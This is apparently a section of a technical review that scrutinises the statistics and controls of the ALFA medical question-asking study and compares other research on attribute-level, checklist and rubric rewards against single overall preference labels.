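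The 12-question gap between the smaller models would be significant if they disagreed on at most 36 questions, for example if only the attribute model was right on 24 and only the coarse model on 12. They would disagree on about 74 if their errors were unrelated. The 7-question gap between the larger models would be significant if they disagreed on at most 11 questions, compared with about 69 for unrelated errors. An exact version of the test, which is more reliable for small counts, lowers the two limits to 30 and 9.

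The smaller models could plausibly be within their limit, but the larger ones probably are not. Checking this would require a list of which questions each model answered correctly, and Li and colleagues published only totals. Even a significant result would apply only to those two trained models, so repeat training runs would still be needed to show that the labels made the difference.

A better argument for a real effect is that the attribute versions beat the coarse model in every comparison. At the smaller size, the coarse model got 253 questions right, while the five ways of combining all six attributes got between 255 and 265. At the larger size, the coarse model got 259 right, and the two attribute versions got 266 and 268. But all the comparisons at each size use the same coarse model, so if that model had an unlucky run, every attribute version at that size would look better than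 it should.

A new test with more questions could show whether there is a true gap between the models. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the test would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, and about 2,900 for a gap of 2.3 points.

### The 56.6% reduction in errors

The abstract of the study says that ALFA reduces diagnostic errors by 56.6%. This figure compares the larger attribute model with the same model before any training. The untrained model made 83 errors, the coarse model 43 and the attribute model 36:

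$$\frac{83-36}{83} = 56.6\% \qquad\qquad \frac{43-36}{43} = 16.3\%$$

The first figure measures the benefit of the whole training process. The second measures the additional reduction compared with training on one overall label, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to label attributes separately. For the smaller model, the two reductions are 53.8% (from 80 errors to 37) and 24.5% (from 49 to 37).

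Training on the overall label therefore also produced most of the improvement, with 31 of the 43 additional correct answers for the smaller model and 40 of the 47 for the larger one.

### More pairs and more policies

The attribute datasets together contain 5.3 times as many pairs as the coarse one. With policy fusion, however, each attribute policy trained on between 10,250 and 12,548 pairs, fewer than the coarse policy's 12,939. But the final model averages six of these policies, and averaging can improve a model regardless of which labels the policies were trained on.

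The experiments lack a control that averages six coarse policies. The rewriting model samples its words at random, so a developer could run it six times on the same forum questions to get six different coarse datasets of about the same size, then train one policy on each and average them. If the averaged policy matched ALFA's accuracy, the improvement would come from averaging and additional rewrites. If ALFA still did better, the attributes would be the more likely cause.

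Data mixing avoids the averaging problem because it trains only one policy. It beat coarse training on both measures at both sizes, with win-rates 2.7 and 2.2 points higher and about 4 and 9 more correct answers. However, the data-mixing policy trained on all 69,141 pairs for about 270 steps, more than five times as many as the coarse policy. A fairer version would draw about 2,157 pairs from each attribute to match the size of the coarse dataset. This would show whether variety helps when the amount of data stays the same.

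Label quality also differs, but this difference favours the coarse model. GPT-4o confirmed 96.6% of the coarse pairs, compared with 93.7% for the highest-scoring attribute, avoiding diagnostic bias. This is surprising, because one of the main reasons for using attributes is that they should be easier to judge than overall quality. A rewrite for overall quality can change everything at once, which probably makes the better version more obvious. The coarse dataset therefore probably contains fewer wrong labels, so the comparison may slightly understate the benefit of separate attributes.

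### Supervised fine-tuning as a control

Li and colleagues also tested whether preference pairs were necessary by using supervised fine-tuning on example questions, with no worse versions for comparison. They trained one model on the original forum questions, another on the improved rewrites and a third on both.

| Training | Win-rate, 3 billion | Accuracy, 3 billion | Win-rate, 8 billion | Accuracy, 8 billion |
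|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on original questions | 61.04% | 78.98% | 58.23% | 85.08% |
| Fine-tuning on improved rewrites | 62.50% | 82.12% | 60.32% | 85.76% |
| Fine-tuning on both | 62.50% | 83.77% | 54.68% | 85.76% |
| DPO, overall label | 65.89% | 83.77% | 66.05% | 85.76% |
| DPO, six attributes | 64.97% | 87.75% | 65.13% | 88.08% |

The ALFA paper concludes that learning from the direction of each difference is essential, because ALFA did better than fine-tuning "despite learning from the same data". The data isn't quite the same, because fine-tuning never uses the worsened questions. Fine-tuning also made two passes through the data instead of one, at ten times the learning rate.

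At both model sizes, the coarse DPO model has the same accuracy as the model fine-tuned on both kinds of question. Training on preference pairs with an overall label therefore improved the win-rate but not the diagnoses. This suggests that ALFA's extra accuracy comes from the attributes, not from preference training in general. But the two comparisons aren't separate evidence for the attributes, because ALFA leads both models by the same 12 and 7 questions.

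Fine-tuning the larger model on the original forum questions was enough to produce most of its gain, raising its accuracy from 72.52% to 85.08%, within a point of the coarse model. The simulator may favour imitation of forum questions because much of the patient system's record consists of replies to forum users, so questions like theirs are more likely to get a useful answer. All of ALFA's pairs also start from forum questions, so some of the gain from preference training may have the same cause.

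The two accuracies for fine-tuning on original questions don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 302. Both do out of 295, so Li and colleagues may have tested those models on a slightly smaller set. This would have little effect on the comparison.

### How much the accuracy test can show

The medical annotators' majority vote disagreed with o1's answer key on about 34 of the 298 questions they checked. A model that always gave the annotators' preferred answer would therefore score 88.6%, only half a point above the larger ALFA model. The gap between the smaller models is 12 questions and the gap between the larger ones is 7, so different answers to a few of the disputed questions could change the result.

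The annotators' votes aren't a perfect standard either. Of the questions, 23 had only one annotator and another 138 had two. Agreement on the correct option was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59. A simple check, requiring no new training, would be to rescore the models' saved answers on only the 264 or so questions where the key and the majority agree.

The module that chooses the final answer also limits accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave it the complete patient record, it scored 86.75%, or 262 correct answers. They describe this as an upper bound, and argue that models scoring higher must have "emergent reasoning abilities" that guide the diagnosis.

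Chance and the format of the record are simpler explanations. The smaller ALFA model scored only 3 questions above the supposed limit of 86.75%, and the best larger one scored 6 above it. A score near 87% has a standard error of about 6 questions. The full record may also be harder to use than a short interview because it contains irrelevant details, in which case 86.75% is not a true upper bound.

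The test leaves little room for improvement. The larger coarse model got 259 questions right, only 3 fewer than the answering module did with full information. Even a model that asked much better questions might not have scored much higher, so the small gap between the two kinds of training doesn't prove that separate attributes add little.

Measuring the information that questions uncover would avoid some of these problems. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long and Wei criticise tests of medical AI that score only the outcome and ignore how the system gathered its evidence. They divide each case into small pieces of evidence and calculate an information coverage rate, which measures how completely the system's questions uncover the necessary pieces. A good question would then count even if the answering module later chose the wrong option. ALFA would also need fuller patient records,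 since no question can uncover information that a record doesn't contain.

### Unfamiliar cases

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 3-billion-parameter models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the models hadn't trained on. They put these questions into the same kind of simulated interview. Across the different ways of combining attributes, ALFA's models "generally outperform or match" the coarse model.

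This test uses new questions and cases that don't come from forum threads, so any advantage from sounding like a forum user should be smaller. The errors in o1's answer key don't affect it either. If the attribute models had just been lucky with the 302 forum questions, they would be less likely to stay ahead on another set.

The result is still modest, since "outperform or match" includes versions that did no better than coarse training. Li and colleagues make a stronger claim elsewhere in the study, that coarse models generalise poorly. Testing on MedQA reuses the same trained models, so the differences in pairs and policies remain, and an unlucky training run for the coarse model would affect both sets of results.

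### Whether to trust the win-rates

The higher win-rates of the coarse models are evidence against separate labels only if GPT-4o is a good judge of questions. Li and colleagues tested this by having it compare human-written questions with questions from five trained models. Questions from verified professionals won 50.52% of the time, while those from other forum users won 35.87%. They take this as evidence that GPT-4o can detect expertise and that their models are approaching human expert quality.

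Very few posts had questions from both groups, so the two groups were mostly responding to different patients. Professionals may choose posts that are harder for the models, which would raise the professionals' win-rate even if the judge couldn't recognise expertise. The difference of nearly 15 points is in the expected direction, but its exact size means little. The five models included the coarse model, so the comparison with experts isn't evidence for separate attributes in particular.

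A judge that can tell professionals from other forum users won't necessarily detect a difference as small as 0.92 points. Even with all 620 questions in ALFA's test set, a win-rate near 65% would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the coarse models' lead could easily be due to chance.

The medical workers' rankings are no more precise. Li and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Of 40 people who said they worked in healthcare in the United States, 12 passed a four-question test, including four nurses, two pharmacists and two physicians. Two or three of the 12 ranked the questions for each of 100 patients.

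Each ranking left out one of the six versions at random, so the coarse and attribute models appeared together in about two-thirds of the rankings. That gives between 133 and 200 direct comparisons, with a standard error of roughly 4 points. Both models had a win-rate of 59.4%, but with this much error, annotators could still prefer either one by several points. Li and colleagues suggest that the annotators' stylistic preferences may explain why their rankings differ from the accuracy results.

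## What other comparisons with overall labels found

ALFA's gains over one overall label were small enough to be partly luck, so results from other tasks matter. Several studies compare "fine-grained" feedback with overall feedback, but the phrase covers three different changes:

- *Averaging:* a judge scores each attribute, and the developer averages the scores into one label per pair. The training algorithm never receives the attributes.
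- *Separation:* each attribute keeps its own pairs, reward model or policy during training, as in ALFA.
- *Location:* the feedback refers to part of a response, such as a sentence, instead of the whole.

A method can combine these changes, but evidence that one of them helps isn't evidence that the others do. If averaging helps, judges probably reach better verdicts when they consider attributes first, but a developer still wouldn't know whether to keep the attributes separate during training.

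### Averaging attribute scores into one label

UltraFeedback gives each response both an overall score and four attribute scores, which allows a clean test of averaging. The pairs that Ivison and colleagues used to compare DPO with PPO were labelled by the mean of the attribute scores. They also made a set of the same size labelled by the overall score, trained Tülu 2 on each set with DPO, and tested both models on 11 benchmarks.

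| Category | Before DPO | Overall score | Mean of attributes | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 | +2.1 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 | −0.6 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 | +1.7 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 | −0.2 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 | +1.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 | +0.7 |

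The attribute labels did better in three categories and slightly worse in the other three. The overall label alone produced 3.5 of the 4.2 points gained. The remaining 0.7 is only a little larger than the half-point difference between the two scores that Ivison and colleagues report for one PPO set-up. Some of it may also come from the faulty overall scores that Argilla found, which averaging avoids. Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage for attribute labels with a Llama model.

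Ivison and colleagues also compare whole datasets. Training on HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs labelled by averaged attribute scores, gave an average score of 58.0. Training on HH-RLHF, with 158,530 pairs labelled by overall human preference, gave 58.1. The researchers take this as further support for scoring attributes, but the two datasets have different prompts, responses and annotators, any of which could explain why the smaller one nearly matched the larger.

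### Three attribute rewards against one overall reward

Wu and colleagues trained a question-answering model with three separate attribute rewards. As a control, they trained another with PPO on a single reward model fitted to the same workers' overall preferences. Workers then examined both models' answers to 200 test questions.

The model with three rewards made fewer errors of every type. Workers judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Two equally complete models would produce a split this uneven (39 wins to 19 losses) only about 1% of the time. The overall reward also reduced factual errors, but the model produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than before PPO.

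The workers were less decisive when asked which answer was better overall. In 200 comparisons, they preferred the model with three rewards 61 times (30.5%) and the other model 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least 12 in the 110 comparisons with a winner would still occur nearly 30% of the time. Confirming a true difference of this size would take about 1,200 comparisons.

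The automatic scores add little to the comparison. On factuality, for instance, the model with three rewards scored 0.816 and the other model 0.781, but the score comes from a reward model used to train only the first. On Rouge, which neither model was trained on, they scored 49.93 and 49.84.

Even the drop in errors has more than one possible cause. The overall reward came only at the end of each answer, and the toxicity experiment had shown that giving rewards earlier can help by itself. Giving all three attribute scores at the end of the answer would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of scoring attributes separately. The overall reward was also a weak baseline, because its model predicted which answer workers preferred only slightly better than chance.

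### Criteria written for each prompt

More recent studies replace fixed attributes with a checklist, or rubric, of criteria written for one prompt. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote such lists for 130,000 instructions from real users. Their procedure was:

1. Have four small models answer the instruction, so that the answers vary in quality.
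2. Have a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters list the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100.
3. Sample two new responses from the policy. The 72-billion model scores each response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and a program also checks any requirement that code can verify.
4. Take the weighted average of the scores and prefer the response with the higher one.
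5. Keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and run DPO.

Viswanathan and colleagues' method still gives DPO one label per pair, so it is a form of averaging over a longer and more specific list of criteria. As one control, they had the same judge give a single score from 0 to 100. As another, they had it score UltraFeedback's four attributes and averaged the results. They also took labels from Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that gives one overall score. The policy was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

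The first three benchmarks in the table test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare general answers. The IFEval score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction under strict checking, and the FollowBench score is the average share of constraints satisfied. The Arena-Hard figures are adjusted for style and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

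| Source of the label | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Mean of four attributes | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

The checklist beat the single score from the same judge on all five benchmarks, by 2.9 to 8.0 points. The four fixed attributes clearly beat the single score on three benchmarks and were within a point of it on the other two. This is fairly good evidence for asking about criteria separately when a developer has to rely on a prompted judge.

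It is weaker evidence for the paper's title, because Skywork gave better results than the checklist on both general benchmarks, and fixed attributes did so on AlpacaEval. Training with the checklist left the model's score on IFEval's strict measure unchanged, although its score on a more lenient version rose from 75.0 to 77.3. The quality of the checklists also matters. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote them without seeing any sample answers, training brought no gain on IFEval or on FollowBench's average.

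One example suggests why a single score does badly. When the judge gave translations into Spanish a single score each, a correct one and a garbled mixture of languages both got 100, so a label based on those scores could not have distinguished the two translations. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct one 95.2 and the garbled one 0.0.

### One score, with the criteria in view

A rubric can also help a judge that gives only one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. In the other, the judge read the whole list and gave one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, which favours using the criteria to guide an overall label over scoring them separately.

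To test where the benefit comes from, they trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. Some versions used a reference answer, either by giving it to the judge or by having another model write the criteria from it.

| What the judge gave | No reference answer | Reference answer used |
|---|---|---|
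| One score, no criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One score, with criteria for the prompt | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Criteria added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. The strongest version scored 12.0 points higher than the weakest, but a good part of that gain came from the reference answer. Criteria written by physicians gave 34.8%, slightly less than criteria written by a model with the reference answer.

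The choice of judge also matters. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges, each with and without criteria.

| Judge during training | With criteria | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

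The smallest judge benefited most, which fits the idea that criteria make up for a judge's limitations, but the gain doesn't shrink steadily as judges get larger. What seems to be the same rubric set-up scored 35.9% in one of the study's experiments and 37.2% in another, and two of the gains are small compared with this apparent noise.

HealthBench scores answers against lists of criteria, so training on such lists prepares a model for the way the test is scored. The best rubric version's relative improvement over the plain score was up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

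### Fixed attributes or a new list for every prompt

ALFA's six attributes are the same for every patient. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list, with correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness weighted equally. This list did worse than the prompt-specific lists, and Gunjal and colleagues conclude that general criteria miss what a particular prompt requires.

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *ARES*, where they generated about 100,000 questions, each with its own weighted criteria, from web documents and trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO. The versions in the table differ only in their reward.

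| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of five other benchmarks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 44.4 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 49.5 |
| Fixed criteria | 46.0 | 45.7 | 54.2 | 51.8 |
| Criteria for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.7 |

Fixed and question-specific criteria both beat the overall score on average, but nearly all of the advantage comes from IFEval. Without IFEval, the advantage is 0.7 points for fixed criteria and 0.2 for question-specific criteria. IFEval's prompts contain requirements about length, keywords and format, and criteria written for each question can include those exact requirements. On health questions, which are closer to ALFA's task, fixed criteria were 1.5 points better than the overall score and question-specific criteria were 3 points worse.

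The two studies may disagree because their criteria came from different sources. Only about 14% of the *ARES* questions concern medicine, and their criteria often test facts from one document. In Li, Bao and colleagues' example, an answer about cold sores receives a large penalty if it doesn't distinguish between two amino acids. Learning to include such facts may do little to help a patient with a different problem.

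Fixed criteria can also do better if training adds them gradually. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) started with one criterion and added another at regular intervals. The newest criterion received half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3 4B, judged responses by comparing them two at a time.

On HealthBench, applying 13 general criteria all at once improved the starting model's score by 8.3%, and using criteria written for each prompt improved it by 13.5%. Adding the 13 general criteria one by one improved it by 14.6%. Most of the extra improvement over applying them all at once came from the gradual schedule, because a version that scored each response on its own instead of in pairs still improved the score by 13.4%. The study included no model trained on a single overall judgement, so it doesn't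 show how much the criteria themselves added.

The schedule was a response to a drop in overall quality when models were trained on one attribute for too long. Motwani and colleagues trained several story-writing models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Each model kept improving on its own criterion, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

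### When good scores add up to a bad answer

The clearest negative result concerns adding up criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO on medical questions, where the reward was a weighted sum of separately checked criteria. It reports two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each case's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training didn't use, such as whether an answer clearly tells the patient to seek emergency care.

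| Qwen3 4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two judges that were given no criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in 94%, but both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

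This happens because, when scores are summed, high scores on easy criteria can make up for a low score on a hard one. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

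Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets the whole group. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and all weights are positive, the two rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{sum}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k} w_i$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$. Suppose a patient has a sudden, severe headache, and the rubric has six criteria of equal weight. Four concern urgency: naming the warning sign, recommending emergency care, explaining why, and saying how soon. Two concern general advice about rest and fluids. An answer that meets only the four urgency criteria scores 0.67 under either formula. Another answer leaves out the recommendation to seek emergency care but meets the other five criteria. It scores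 0.83 under the sum and 0.33 under grouping.

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method, in the last row of the table, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single score informed by the criteria works better than a sum of separate scores. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the loss, so length was not the main problem.

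None of these versions matched the untrained model's appropriateness, though that model's answers were also cautious and left out much of what the detailed criteria require. The study doesn't include a model trained on a plain overall score, and such a model might have had its own faults, but the result applies directly to summing rewards.

### Feedback on marked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark passages they disliked in a model's response, and the same model then revised those passages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of earlier and later versions of the responses, and compared it with the same model trained on ordinary preferences between two sampled responses. They rated the models with Elo scores, where a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$.

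| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Overall preference between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and version with one passage revised | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and fully revised version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive revisions, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

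With the same number of pairs, training on successive revisions led training on overall preferences by 155 points among human judges, an expected win rate of about 71%. With all 1,303 pairs, the lead was 169 points, or 73%. The human evaluation had only 263 comparisons across seven models, so the 95% interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points (a win rate of 51% to 81%). GPT-4 judged 2,898 comparisons, which gave a narrower win-rate interval of 77% to 84%.

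The revised pairs differ from the ordinary ones in more than the feedback. Their preferred responses are improved texts that the model didn't originally write, whereas an ordinary pair may consist of two mediocre responses. The models trained on revisions had also been fine-tuned on the fully revised responses beforehand, unlike the preference model. This supervised fine-tuning had no visible effect alone (1377, against 1383 for the starting model), so it probably doesn't explain the lead, but it may have made the later training work better. A useful control would be to ask the model to improve its responses without any marked passages. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from rewriting rather than from people's detailed feedback.

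The table also includes a comparison similar to ALFA's. Pairs of original and fully revised responses combine every improvement in one label, while pairs of successive revisions separate the improvements. With equal numbers of pairs, the separated version was 8 points ahead when people judged and 15 points behind when GPT-4 judged, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The improvements themselves mattered here, but splitting them into separate pairs had no detectable effect.

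Detailed feedback doesn't always help, even when it costs more to collect. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of text-to-image models, reports at least one setting in which detailed feedback brought no immediate benefit. The result depended on the model and the attributes chosen, and the researchers advise people with a fixed annotation budget to check which kind of feedback is worth buying.

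### The comparisons side by side

The table covers the studies that trained a model on an overall label or score as a control. Gains are relative to that control, in points unless stated otherwise.

| Study | What replaced the overall label | What stayed the same | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Mean of four attribute scores (DPO) | Source responses, number of pairs, starting model | +0.7 on average |
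| Viswanathan and colleagues | Mean of four attribute scores (DPO) | Instructions, judge, starting model | −0.7 to +5.3 on five benchmarks |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Checklist for each instruction, partly checked by programs (DPO) | Instructions, judge, starting model | +2.9 to +8.0 on five benchmarks |
| Wu and colleagues | Three attribute rewards, two of them given during the answer (PPO) | Questions, annotators, starting model | Fewer errors of each type; 61 wins and 49 losses overall, within chance |
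| Gunjal and colleagues | One score with prompt-specific criteria in view (GRPO) | Prompts, judge, starting model | +8.1 without reference answers, +4.2 with them; +0.1 to +4.7 across four judges |
| Li, Bao and colleagues | Fixed criteria (GRPO) | Questions, algorithm, starting model | +2.3 on average, +0.7 without IFEval |
| Li, Bao and colleagues | Criteria for each question (GRPO) | Questions, algorithm, starting model | +3.2 on average, +0.2 without IFEval |
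| CH-Wang and colleagues | Successive revisions of marked passages (a variant of DPO) | Number of pairs, original model | +155 Elo, an expected win rate of about 71% |
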